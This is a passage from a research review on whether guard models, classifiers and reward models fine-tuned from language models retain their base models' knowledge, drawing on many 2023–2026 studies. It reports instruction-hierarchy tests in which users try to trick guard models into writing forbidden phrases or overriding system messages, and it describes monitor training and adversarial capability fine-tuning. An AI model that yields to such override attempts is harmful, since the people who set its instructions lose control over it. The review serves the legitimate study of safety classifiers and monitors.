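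Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information from the training data instead. Before the model trains on each of n examples, they record its loss on that example. They add up these losses and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

EDL = (sum of the losses before each example) − n × (final loss on new examples).

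Excess description length (EDL) estimates how many bits of useful information the model has absorbed. If its loss is 2.2 bits on the first example, 1.2 on the second and 0.2 from then on, it has absorbed (2.2 − 0.2) + (1.2 − 0.2) = 3 bits, which looks like the revival of an existing ability. If the loss instead falls steadily from 2.2 to 0.2 over 1,000 examples, the average excess is 1 bit and the total is about 1,000 bits, which looks more like new learning. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that, on tasks including arithmetic and science questions, bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out much of the ability.

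A low EDL doesn't by itself prove that retraining revived an ability. One example can be enough to identify which of many simple rules applies, even if the model never followed that rule before. Donoway and colleagues also show that the loss can drop quickly at first just because the model has learned the answer format. A retrained guard model would probably show such a drop as it stopped answering "safe" to everything. The loss after that initial drop is more informative, as is a comparison with a model known to lack the ability.

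Some interventions avoid the risk of reteaching a lost ability because they only remove things from the model. Palit and colleagues subtracted part of each weight change, which gave the model no old facts to learn from, so any facts that reappeared must have survived. The pruning by Jain and colleagues avoids this risk almost as well.

### Repairing real classifiers

None of the models in these retraining experiments was a text classifier or a reward model. The letter counters come closest, since they also learned to give a single short answer. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did study classifiers in *HyperRepair*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 12 datasets, seven of which are classification tasks such as detecting hate speech, sorting contract clauses and recognising what a user wants. Most of the training sets had 4,000 examples. The models kept their word heads,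 so they are generative classifiers.

Tang and colleagues then attached a small side network to each model and left the adapter switched on. The side network takes in hidden states from six layers and adds a correction to the final hidden state just before the word head. It has about 10 million weights, or 0.13% of the model's size. A gate turns the correction off for prompts from the classification task. For a new classifier, a second network generates the side network's weights based on how fine-tuning shifted the hidden states on 150 general prompts. They trained this second network on nine other fine-tuned models.

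Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers from the base model, the classifier and the repaired classifier, in that order.

| Classifier | Competition maths | Short programs (HumanEval) | Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Qwen | 39.3 → 0.0 → 37.2 | 56.1 → 0.0 → 41.5 | 71.8 → 67.4 → 65.7 |
| Contract clauses, Qwen | 39.3 → 3.6 → 39.4 | 56.1 → 22.0 → 34.8 | 71.8 → 55.0 → 62.9 |
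| Hate speech, Llama | 19.9 → 0.0 → 1.2 | 36.6 → 0.0 → 15.9 | 64.0 → 36.8 → 34.6 |
| Contract clauses, Llama | 19.9 → 0.0 → 10.8 | 36.6 → 0.0 → 14.6 | 64.0 → 28.1 → 28.4 |

The Qwen hate-speech classifier solved no maths problems and wrote no working programs, but its exam score fell by only 4.4 points. The exam compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This result is close to the theory's prediction that writing would be suppressed while much of the knowledge stayed intact. The Llama classifiers' exam scores fell further, much of the way towards the 25% expected from guessing, and the repair didn't raise them appreciably. The knowledge behind the lost points may be gone, or it may survive in a form that a correction at the last layer can't recover.

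The damage also varied between similar tasks. A Qwen model trained on SNIPS, a set of requests to a voice assistant, scored 0% in maths, while one trained on MASSIVE, another set of user requests, scored 43.4%, slightly above the base model.

Tang and colleagues report that, across the three datasets in their main test, repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on 15 general tests. I expect that the repair recovered a smaller share of the performance that had been lost.

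Some scores ended well above the base model's, which revival alone can't explain. On a set of school science questions, the Qwen contract classifier rose from 53.8% to 65.4%, although the base model had scored only 51.4%. The repair training used labelled examples for the same kinds of test, including 7,466 maths problems, so it must have taught the models something new. Attaching the side network to an untouched base model would show how much.

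However, retraining can't have taught the models most of the maths ability they recovered. A side network with 10 million weights could hardly solve 37% of competition problems by itself, so the Qwen hate-speech classifier's hidden states must still have held most of what was needed to solve them. Pruning supports this conclusion in one case. Tang and colleagues tested FAPM, an existing method that prunes a fine-tuned model's weight changes, and found that it raised the Qwen contract classifier's maths score from 3.6% to 28.5%. FAPM left the SNIPS classifier's score at zero, whereas the side network raised it to 35.8%.

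These results apply fairly directly to guard models that generate their labels as text and were trained with LoRA. They are weaker evidence about reward models with a scalar head, whose training never involves the word head. A comparable test would put the base model's original word head back on the reward model, retrain a small number of weights on one set of independent facts, and test the model on another. Training a new word head from scratch would make the result harder to interpret, because a head with 524 million weights could learn a lot by itself.

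## Asking fine-tuned classifiers to write and answer questions

Prompting the converted model as if it were still a chatbot is a simpler test than retraining it. Two groups have done this. OpenAI's guard models still answered exam questions about as well as the models they came from, but a clinical classifier built from Llama wrote strings of meaningless fragments.

### A guard model used as a chatbot

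In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two guard models with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights, built from its general-purpose gpt-oss models. Each takes a written policy and a text, generates written reasoning about how the policy applies, and outputs a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) traces the approach to an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

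OpenAI recommends the guard models only for labelling, but anyone can download the weights and chat with them. OpenAI's report *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) therefore compares each guard model with its base model on a range of chat tests, to check whether the guard models meet OpenAI's safety standards in chat too. Each cell below gives the base model's score and then the guard model's, in per cent.

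| Test | 120b models | 20b models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels under several policies at once | 32.5 → 46.3 | 32.1 → 43.6 |
| Exam questions in 14 languages, low reasoning effort | 74.1 → 78.1 | 67.0 → 72.2 |
| Exam questions in 14 languages, high reasoning effort | 81.3 → 80.9 | 75.7 → 76.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions), correct | 16.8 → 14.2 | 6.7 → 7.2 |
| PersonQA (facts about people), correct | 29.8 → 29.7 | 15.5 → 14.2 |
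| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2 → 99.3 | 88.1 → 86.7 |
| Resisting a user's attempt to override the system message | 78.0 → 72.8 | 63.9 → 51.2 |
| Withholding a phrase that the system message forbids | 91.2 → 80.7 | 79.3 → 64.2 |
| Withholding a phrase that the developer message forbids | 90.9 → 78.9 | 66.1 → 43.9 |

The first row is a strict measure because a text counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy supplied. On two easier moderation sets, the guard models gained between 2.5 and 4.2 points. The training therefore improved classification but barely changed the exam scores at high effort.

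At low reasoning effort, the guard models did better than their base models, and the smaller one gained 9.3 points in Swahili. Training on policies is very unlikely to have taught it enough facts in Swahili to explain that gain. The training may have made the models reason more thoroughly at the low setting, but OpenAI doesn't report the length of their reasoning.

SimpleQA gives the clearest sign of lost knowledge. The larger guard model scored 2.6 points lower than its base model, which means about 15% fewer correct answers. SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions, so this drop is roughly three times the standard error and probably not chance. The rate of wrong answers also rose, from 78.2% to 82.2%, so the model wasn't just declining to answer more often. The smaller guard model shows no such loss, so the damage to recall of obscure facts is modest at most.

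The safety scores fell more consistently. On OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests, the guard models mostly stayed within three points of their base models. On a harder set based on longer, realistic conversations, both guard models gave safe answers less often than their base models in nine of the eleven categories. The larger model fell from 95.0% to 86.4% on conversations about the intent to self-harm, and the smaller one fell from 74.4% to 65.7% on violent wrongdoing, though it improved from 86.6% to 96.7% on sexual content involving minors. OpenAI describes the declines as minor degradations in certain categories, which seems to slightly understate how widespread they were.

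The last four rows of the table concern the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should obey the system message over the developer's message, and the developer's over the user's. In one test, the system message forbids a phrase such as "access granted" and the user tries to trick the model into writing it. OpenAI made twelve such comparisons, including two tests on protecting passwords, and the guard model did worse in ten, even though OpenAI had trained the guard models on examples of conflicting messages. OpenAI says it doesn't know why. The result fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning changes a model's behavior before it damages its underlying knowledge.

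OpenAI relied on an earlier estimate for the guard models rather than repeating its most serious safety test, because they came from the same base models and their training added no biological or cybersecurity data. The estimate came from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for which staff acted as attackers and fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology, chemistry and cyber attacks. The fine-tuned model stayed below the level that OpenAI calls "High" capability.

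That argument assumes that classification training added nothing an attacker could build on. This is reasonable, though not proven, given how hard OpenAI had already tried to bring out the base model's dangerous abilities. The argument still holds if the guard models lost some of those abilities, because they would then pose less risk. OpenAI treated the classifier as though it might still have all of its base model's abilities.

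### A clinical classifier that stopped writing

Yoon and colleagues wanted a model that could both predict a clinical outcome and explain its prediction. They first checked whether ordinary classification training would preserve the ability to explain. They added a classification head to a language model, trained it only on yes/no labels, and asked it at intervals to write an answer in a set format. A program counted the answers it could parse.

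After the 11th epoch there were almost none. By the 13th, typical outputs were fragments such as "Pom" and "uppy" repeated in no sensible order, mixed with pieces of Portuguese words.

The settings they list are for their main model, but the classification-only run probably shared most of them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using rank-8 LoRA on the attention weights only, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, for up to 20 epochs. The adapter has about 6.8 million weights, less than 0.1% of the model. Only the number of epochs looks aggressive.

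Agreement between the written answers and the classification head also declined from the start of training. Yoon and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and they interpreted the decline as early damage to the text. But agreement could also fall because the classification head improved while the written answers stayed as poor as they were. Before training, Llama was bad at one of the main tasks, predicting which patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. When it predicted a death in writing, it was right only 14% of the time. The collapse after epoch 11 is much harder to explain by improvement in the head alone.

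Their remedy, CLSGen, keeps the word head and trains both heads together. The loss is

L_total = L_gen + L_cls,

where L_cls is the cross-entropy on the yes/no label and L_gen is the next-token loss on a written explanation followed by the label in words. Another language model wrote the explanations. It had up to five attempts per patient, and Yoon and colleagues kept the first explanation that led to the correct label. This discarded many of the hardest cases. In the development data for 30-day mortality, none of the five attempts succeeded for 138 of the 302 patients who died.

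With both losses, 97.6% to 100% of the outputs were parsable, depending on the task, and a separate language model judged more than 99% of the explanations readable. The two heads sometimes disagreed, with a kappa of about 0.61 on the two mortality tasks and 0.87 on a task of checking claims about clinical trials.

Classification didn't suffer. For 30-day mortality, the model scored a patient who died higher than one who survived in 85.9% of comparisons. A small convolutional network, a much older design, achieved 85.8%, so a language model's broader abilities seem to have added almost nothing on this task. They helped more with the claims, where the language model achieved 94.6% and the convolutional network 85.3%.

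These results don't show how much of Llama's general ability the second loss protected. The dual-head model was trained on the same kind of explanation it was tested on, so it might explain a prognosis fluently even if it had become worse at algebra or French.

### Garbled text doesn't show that knowledge is gone

Even a simple change in the final hidden states can ruin the text an old word head produces. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) worked out one way this happens. They trained language models to rank responses from best to worst, scoring each response by the average log-probability of its own words. A version of Llama 2 learned to pick the best response in 99.5% of unseen lists, but within 504 steps nearly everything it wrote was the meaningless token "textt". The same kind of collapse occurred in 14 of the 17 base models they tried.

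The cause was a shift in the final hidden states that was nearly identical for every token and prompt, much like the one that hid old facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments. Here the shift raised the score of "textt" above every other token's almost everywhere. When Li and colleagues subtracted half of the shift's effect on the token scores while the collapsed Llama model wrote, the share of degenerate outputs on 60 new prompts fell from 100% to 0%. The subtraction involved no further training, so the model's ability to write must have survived the fine-tuning.

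Their models had no scalar head, but a standard reward model has the same blind spot. Adding the same shift b to the hidden states of both responses leaves the difference between their scores unchanged:

w·(h_chosen + b) − w·(h_rejected + b) = w·h_chosen − w·h_rejected.

A shared shift in the final hidden states therefore doesn't raise a reward model's loss, however badly it would garble the text from the old word head. The loss doesn't directly encourage such a shift either, so training won't necessarily produce a large one. The repeated fragments in the clinical classifier's output look a lot like this kind of collapse, but Yoon and colleagues didn't try subtracting a shift.

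*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a compact guard model whose developers deleted every row of the word head except the 20 needed for its labels. This shrank the head from 262.6 million weights to about 41,000. The deletion alone prevents the model from writing "Canberra", even if its other layers still represent the answer.

Multiple-choice exams test knowledge better here, because a nonsense token can't outrank the listed answers. Two older experiments gave one such exam, MMLU, to models trained to produce vectors instead of text. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that a model trained only to turn texts into vectors for search scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when its old word head was put back. In *CLAMP* (2023), the chat model Vicuna fell from 55.7% to 34.9% after LoRA training to give matching items similar vectors.

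A model that scores no better than guessing may still retain the knowledge. Probes can help determine whether it does. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used probes in small artificial worlds where they knew exactly what information each model had started with. They then trained the models on a task that used only part of that information.

After supervised training, the models still held the part of the ignored information that helped to predict the next token, and probes could recover it 98% as well as before. But the models had largely stopped using the ignored information, and their decisions were only 15% as sensitive to it as before. Erasing information took 50,000 steps with very strong weight decay, and this affected only information that helped neither with the task nor with predicting the next token.

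Weight decay is unlikely to have erased much in the clinical classifier. Its listed strength is 0.01, a hundredth of the value in the artificial-world experiments, and with LoRA it shrinks the adapter, not the frozen weights. In those experiments, when some information accounted for very little of the variation in the hidden states, a new linear readout took as long to learn it as it would have on an untrained network, even though a probe could still recover it well. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that the information was erased.

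### Possible reasons for the different results

The obvious difference is that OpenAI's models write their labels while the clinical classifier computes a score. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, provide the best evidence that training a model to write labels, even very short ones, can leave its wider abilities intact. They trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA to answer "1" or "0" when asked whether a conversation involved cyber harm. After 42,000 examples, the model's score went from 59.5% to 59.6% on a hard multiple-choice exam and from 85.4% to 85.6% on a test of following instructions. Their learning rate was five times Yoon and colleagues', and their adapter was larger, so a high learning rate or a large adapter is not enough to cause a collapse.

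The training even improved some kinds of writing. When Martin and Roger let the model reason before answering, it classified better, although the training had not included any reasoning. Models trained this way also mentioned dangerous actions more often when asked to summarise what an AI agent had done.

But training a classifier to write its labels doesn't guarantee this. The Qwen hate-speech classifier that Tang and colleagues tried to repair also wrote its labels, and it scored zero on maths and programming. The prompt may account for some of the difference. Martin and Roger's prompt sets out the criteria and asks for only "1" or "0", so the base model would already put most of its probability on those two answers, and training would probably do little to suppress other words in general. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by training the same model with and without the instruction.

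OpenAI's approach also has the model write out its reasoning during training, so it constantly practises writing. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports a similar outcome for a judge model trained on written judgements. That model was trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and scored about as well as the official chat version on general tests. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show what the judge training itself preserved.

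Some developers also train the model to write, as Yoon and colleagues did with their second loss. *ULME* (2026) trains one set of weights both to produce search vectors and to write. On two general-knowledge exams and a maths test, its models matched or beat versions trained only to write, except for one score that was 0.1 points lower.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the language-model head on a reward model and gave the text-generation loss 1% of the total weight. Accuracy on an unfamiliar set of human preferences rose from 73.4% to 79.8%, and from 70.3% to 78.7% with a tenth of the training data. These figures measure scoring, not writing, but they suggest that standard reward training damages something in the hidden states that a little text prediction protects.

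Reinforcement learning may itself cause less forgetting than training on fixed labels. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods at equal performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better. How much a model forgot depended on how far its output probabilities on the new task had moved from the base model's. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs and tends to find a solution close to the base model. This would fit OpenAI's result, but nobody has trained gpt-oss on the same policies with ordinary supervised learning to see whether it forgets more.

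Eleven epochs is also a lot of training for a classifier. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model from Cohere, says the developers trained their reward model for one epoch on the first dataset because performance tended to collapse during a second. Yoon and colleagues' own dual-head model did best on the mortality tasks at epoch 5. A developer choosing the best version of a classifier would probably stop well before the text broke down, though perhaps not before it began to deteriorate.

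In the *ECHO* experiments with full fine-tuning, when the collapse began depended on the sum of the learning rate over all steps. By this rough measure, 11 epochs on the larger of Yoon and colleagues' datasets (34,759 training examples) would amount to about five times one pass through Martin and Roger's data, while 11 epochs on the smaller one (1,260 examples) would amount to less than a fifth of a pass. The length of training is therefore a good explanation for the contrast if the collapse happened on the larger dataset, but a poor one otherwise.

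Size could also matter. The clinical classifier had 8 billion weights, and OpenAI's smaller guard model did worse relative to its base model than the larger one did on most of the instruction tests. The evidence is stronger for very small models. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes guard models with about 145 million weights, which can classify text but not write it. Two of them sorted 8% and 1% of banking questions into the right topic. A third, Omni, got 59% right, compared with 70% for the general-purpose model it came from. Since Omni kept most of that ability, a small classifier can retain abilities outside its safety task if its developers design the training for it.

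Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time, or to have published a test of a standard scalar reward model with its old word head put back, even though many such models are available to download. Yoon and colleagues' experiment would be a good starting point. Training the same Llama model on the same patients with written labels, and saving a copy after each epoch, would show whether the type of label or the number of epochs causes the damage. Adding a multiple-choice exam to the writing test would show whether the model also loses knowledge.

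### Failures close to the training data

General benchmarks can also miss damage that appears only on the kind of text the classifier was trained to judge. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to detect cyber harm, then gave it similar conversations with a new question, "Is the user French?" The model had answered correctly before the training, but now it kept answering yes for the harmful conversations, as if the question were still about cyber harm. They call this "sticking". They also saw "overflowing", in which a model asked only about cyber attacks began to flag chemical harm and misinformation.

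None of this lowered the scores on the exam or the standard test of following instructions. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both problems and reduced accuracy on the original task only slightly. Most of the benefit of classification training remained even when 200,000 instruction examples followed just 3,000 classification examples. Mixing the two kinds of data worked less well, because a label contributes one token to the loss and an average instruction example about 4,000.

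Testing a guard model therefore takes more than questions about capitals and algebra. The model may answer those perfectly and still be unable to answer a simple new question about a conversation that resembles its training data.

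## Knowledge that classifiers use beyond their labels

A guard model may still be able to pass an exam without using that knowledge when it labels a text. But if it flags a cleaning tip that involves mixing bleach and ammonia, and none of its classifier training examples mentioned either chemical, its decision probably depends on chemistry that the base model learned.

### Where fine-tuned models lose facts

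Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, measured how many facts survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words, on several tasks. For each layer of each fine-tuned model, they trained a new head to predict missing words in Wikipedia text, keeping the layers frozen. They then tested whether that head could complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is …". A fact counted as lost if BERT could supply it from at least one layer but the fine-tuned model couldn't supply it from any. The percentages below are shares of the facts BERT could supply.

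| Fine-tuning task | Facts lost | New facts gained |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring web passages for relevance to a query | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Predicting missing words in the same passages | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Marking the answer to a question in a passage | 55.0% | 15.8% |
| The same, with some unanswerable questions | 53.3% | 18.8% |

The passage scorer is the closest of these to a reward model, because it gives a query and a passage a single score. It lost fewer facts than the models that mark answers. Wallat and colleagues suggest that judging relevance requires knowledge of how things are related, while a model that marks answers can find them in the passage. But the two kinds of model were also trained on different text, so the task may not be the only cause. Any retraining would probably change some borderline facts between right and wrong, so the scorer's net loss of about 18% may be a fairer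 estimate of the damage than 34.8%.

All the models were nearly identical up to layer 6, and most of the losses appeared in the last few layers. The similarity in the early layers is limited evidence that the models kept their knowledge, because BERT's own recall rises steeply only after layer 8, so those layers had few facts to lose.

BERT is very small by current standards, and larger models seem to store facts further from the output. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* describes a 2026 attempt to erase chosen facts by changing different layers. Changes at layer 30 left the facts in place, changes at layers 9 and 16 reduced recall to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi, and changes at layer 2 damaged the model's handling of other languages in general. If a conversion mainly alters the last layers of a model like this, most of its facts should survive.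 However, these experiments were deliberate attempts at erasure in a model that still wrote text, so they don't show how deep the changes from classification training go.

Probing only the last layer can also underestimate what a model knows. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that a factual attribute became harder to extract in later layers, especially when the prompt was a question. The late layers help predict the next word, which after a question is often a filler such as "The". Larger models kept more of the factual information.

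### Decodable facts that don't affect the score

A reward model can represent a fact perfectly without using it in the score. Suppose the final hidden state has two numbers, one for fluency and one for whether the named capital of Australia is correct (1 if it is, −1 if not). A fluent answer with "Canberra" gives h = (2, 1), and the same answer with "Sydney" gives (2, −1). A probe with weights (0, 1) distinguishes the two answers, but a reward head with weights (1, 0) scores both 2.

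A real scalar head likewise responds to a single direction in the final hidden state, so a probe can extract a lot of information there that doesn't affect the score. Information at earlier layers can still affect the score if later layers move it into the direction the head uses.

High probe accuracy may also come from the probe itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend a check called a control task, in which researchers give the inputs random labels and train the same kind of probe on them. They then calculate

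selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and it may have enough capacity to memorise its training data. A score of 55% on the random labels would give a selectivity of 40 points and much better evidence that the hidden states contain the property. The heads in *BERTnesia* had about 24 million weights each, so they may have stored some facts themselves. That makes the comparisons between models more reliable than the absolute counts.

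Control tasks don't show that the model uses the information, though. For that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Amnesic probing removes the direction u that a probe has found:

h̃ = h − (h·u / ‖u‖²)u.

In the example above, this turns (2, 1) into (2, 0), and the score stays at 2. With reward weights of (1, 1), the score would have fallen from 3 to 2, which would show that it depended on the fact. An unchanged score is harder to interpret in a large model, because the same information may reach the output by another route. Removing a direction can also damage other information that overlaps with it.

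Activation patching copies part of a hidden state from one input to another. A researcher could copy the "correct capital" component from the Canberra answer into the Sydney answer and see whether the score rises. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to find candidates for such tests. A probe used only as a live monitor can be useful without these tests, though.

Fine-tuning a model on a few facts may let it use others it learned in pretraining. Xu and Chen (2025) proved in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* that a simple model fine-tuned on questions and answers can produce facts from pretraining that the fine-tuning data didn't include. The fine-tuning data must cover enough of the ways the pretraining data expressed that kind of fact. The result also holds for low-rank fine-tuning. By analogy, preference pairs about some capital cities might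 train a reward model to use information it learned about others in pretraining, but the proof doesn't cover reward models.

### Students that outperform their labels

Researchers can test whether a capable model's knowledge affects its output, without examining its hidden states, by training it on labels known to be faulty and seeing whether it becomes more accurate than the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model (the supervisor) on correct labels and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a larger model (the student) on those labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to provide a ceiling for comparison.

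They measured the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that matches its supervisor's accuracy has a PGR of 0.

On 22 language classification tasks, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered from almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when the two models were close in size. Students did worst on reward modelling, which used the preference data behind ChatGPT. There they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

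A student can become more accurate than its labels without any prior knowledge. If a random 40% of the labels are wrong, a new model with enough data can still learn the correct rule, because the errors cancel out. But the supervisors' errors weren't random, since they depended on which examples are hard for a small model. Larger students also agreed less often with the supervisor's wrong labels, although they had more capacity to memorise them. In a separate test on seven of the language tasks, the largest models often did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after full fine-tuning. A model can't learn common sense from five examples, so much of the ability must have come from pretraining.

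### Copied errors

The main objection is that a student may learn to predict what its supervisor would say. This happened to some extent. Burns and colleagues found that students' rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. In a two-way classification task, that is possible only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. In reward modelling with a large gap between student and supervisor, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the training data.

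But copying doesn't seem to explain most of the poor result for reward models. Stopping training at the best moment, which requires correct labels to identify, raised recovery by only about 5 percentage points. The students may have had less relevant knowledge to begin with, since a base model trained on general text might represent sentiment more clearly than the preferences of ChatGPT's annotators. Extra training on text without preference labels helped reward models more than any other method tested on them.

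For language tasks, adding an extra loss term worked better. The term rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

Later theory also attributes the gain to imperfect imitation. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises results in which students improve on their supervisors more when they fit the supervisors' labels less closely. The supervisor's most worrying errors are therefore simple, consistent ones. If a supervisor always prefers the longer answer, the student can learn that rule easily, whatever else it knows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a misaligned supervisor could pass on its misalignment this way, but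 doesn't test this.

Students have done better in some recent experiments on reward models. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained scalar reward models with LoRA, using Llama models with 1 billion weights to supervise students with 8 billion. Ordinary training recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap, depending on the dataset. A figure above 100% means that the student beat the model trained on correct labels. The models had already had chat training, which probably taught them a lot about what people prefer. PGR is also unstable when the gap is small. In one experiment with Qwen models, the gap was less than 0.1 points, so a student that improved by 0.8 points recovered about 1,000% of it.

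The gains were less reliable on preference data from other sources. Le and colleagues suspected that training moved the hidden states towards features specific to one dataset, so they added a penalty for moving away from the original model:

loss = preference loss + λ × (mean squared change in the response's final-layer hidden states).

This penalty, called ANCHOR, helped a Llama student trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset. The student's lead over its supervisor grew from 1.7 to 3.6 points on that dataset and from 1.5 to 8.2 points on a different helpfulness dataset. This suggests that the original hidden states contained information useful for judging unfamiliar responses, and that ordinary training discarded some of it. ANCHOR didn't help everywhere, and one Qwen student still did 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on unfamiliar data.

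Faulty labels were also only a small part of the problem. With ordinary training, students scored an average of 6.4 points below the ceiling on unfamiliar datasets. When they trained on correct labels from the original dataset instead, they still scored about 5.2 points below it.

The largest reported improvement comes from AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes experiments at Anthropic in which a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights supervised a student with 4 billion on chat preferences. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours.

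Several of the agents' methods draw directly on the student's existing knowledge. One, which reached 0.78, first measures which of two responses the untrained student prefers by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B". It then estimates when the supervisor is unreliable and relies more on the student's preference in those cases. When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it improved accuracy by only 0.5 points, within the noise. They found that the base model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that asking for a single letter was a poor way to elicit the model's knowledge.

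### Merging a mathematics model into a reward model

Researchers can also add knowledge to a reward model and see whether its scores improve. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, combined a reward model with a language model that had trained on worked maths problems. Both came from the same base model, so they could average the two sets of weights:

θ_merged = λθ_maths + (1 − λ)θ_reward.

They used λ = 0.35 and kept the reward model's scalar head unchanged. The maths model had never trained on preference pairs, and the merged model got no further training.

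The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the better response higher. The last column gives the percentage of school maths problems solved when the reward model picked one of 16 answers written by a chat model.

| Reward model | Maths pairs | Code pairs | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 35.3 |
| Merged with MetaMath (maths) | 79.6 | 85.7 | 40.7 |
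| Merged with MAmmoTH (maths) | 85.2 | 84.1 | 40.5 |
| Merged with a code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | – |
| Mistral | 55.0 | 93.5 | 44.2 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH2-Plus (maths) | 85.0 | 92.6 | 46.6 |

The gains in maths are large, but merging does two things at once. If we write each model as the base weights plus a change Δ, the merged model is

θ_base + 0.35Δ_maths + 0.65Δ_reward.

Merging therefore also undoes about a third of the reward training, which might help by itself. The code model provides a rough control, because merging with it shrinks the reward training by the same amount. Merging with the code model raised the maths score by only 3.6 points, compared with 11.4 and 17.0 for the maths models, so most of the maths gain probably comes from knowledge of maths. The gain in code scores is harder to explain, because the maths models raised them about as much as the code model did. This could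 reflect either better general reasoning or the weaker reward training.

Some of the gain on maths pairs could also come from recognising the style of a good solution. Style is a weaker explanation for the gain on the best-of-16 test, where one chat model wrote all the answers, and that gain was indeed smaller. Even so, the reward head must have been able to use some of the added knowledge, which is good evidence that what a model learns from text can affect a scalar score, at least when both models stay close enough to their common base. Accuracy fell when λ was large, and Lin and colleagues recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5.

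### Keeping the word head on a reward model

Instead of adding knowledge, Yang and colleagues tried to preserve what the base model had by keeping the word head on their reward model. Training minimises

L_total = (1 − α)L_reward + αL_text.

L_reward is the usual loss on preference pairs. In the version that worked best, L_text is −log σ(β log π(y_chosen | x)), which falls as the word head gives the chosen response a higher probability.

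Accuracy also rose from 71.2% to 73.4% on a second unfamiliar set of preferences, a smaller gain than on the first set, described earlier. On data like the training data, where general knowledge should matter less, it rose only from 72.1% to 73.2%.

With the layers completely frozen, a small nonlinear network trained on the original hidden states reached only 63.8% on familiar data, and it did no better with 400,000 pairs than with 40,000. The hidden states therefore need some adjustment before a small head can predict preferences well. Le and colleagues likewise got the best results from the weakest of the three ANCHOR penalties they tried.

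The text loss may also help because it trains the model on the chosen responses, which gives it extra information about what people prefer. The other text losses that Yang and colleagues tried also used the preference labels, so their results can't separate this effect from the preservation of knowledge. ANCHOR's penalty contains no information about preferences and still helps on unfamiliar data, which makes preservation the more likely explanation for at least part of the gain. Both methods might preserve the base model's value leanings along with its knowledge.

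Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that reward models generalise poorly mainly because the lengths of their hidden states vary too much. A longer hidden state gives a more extreme score even if its direction is the same, so a reward model can become overconfident about an unfamiliar response.

Generative reward models keep the word head and drop the scalar one. They write a critique of two responses and then name the better one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) expresses this as

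P(critique, verdict) = P(critique) × P(verdict | critique),

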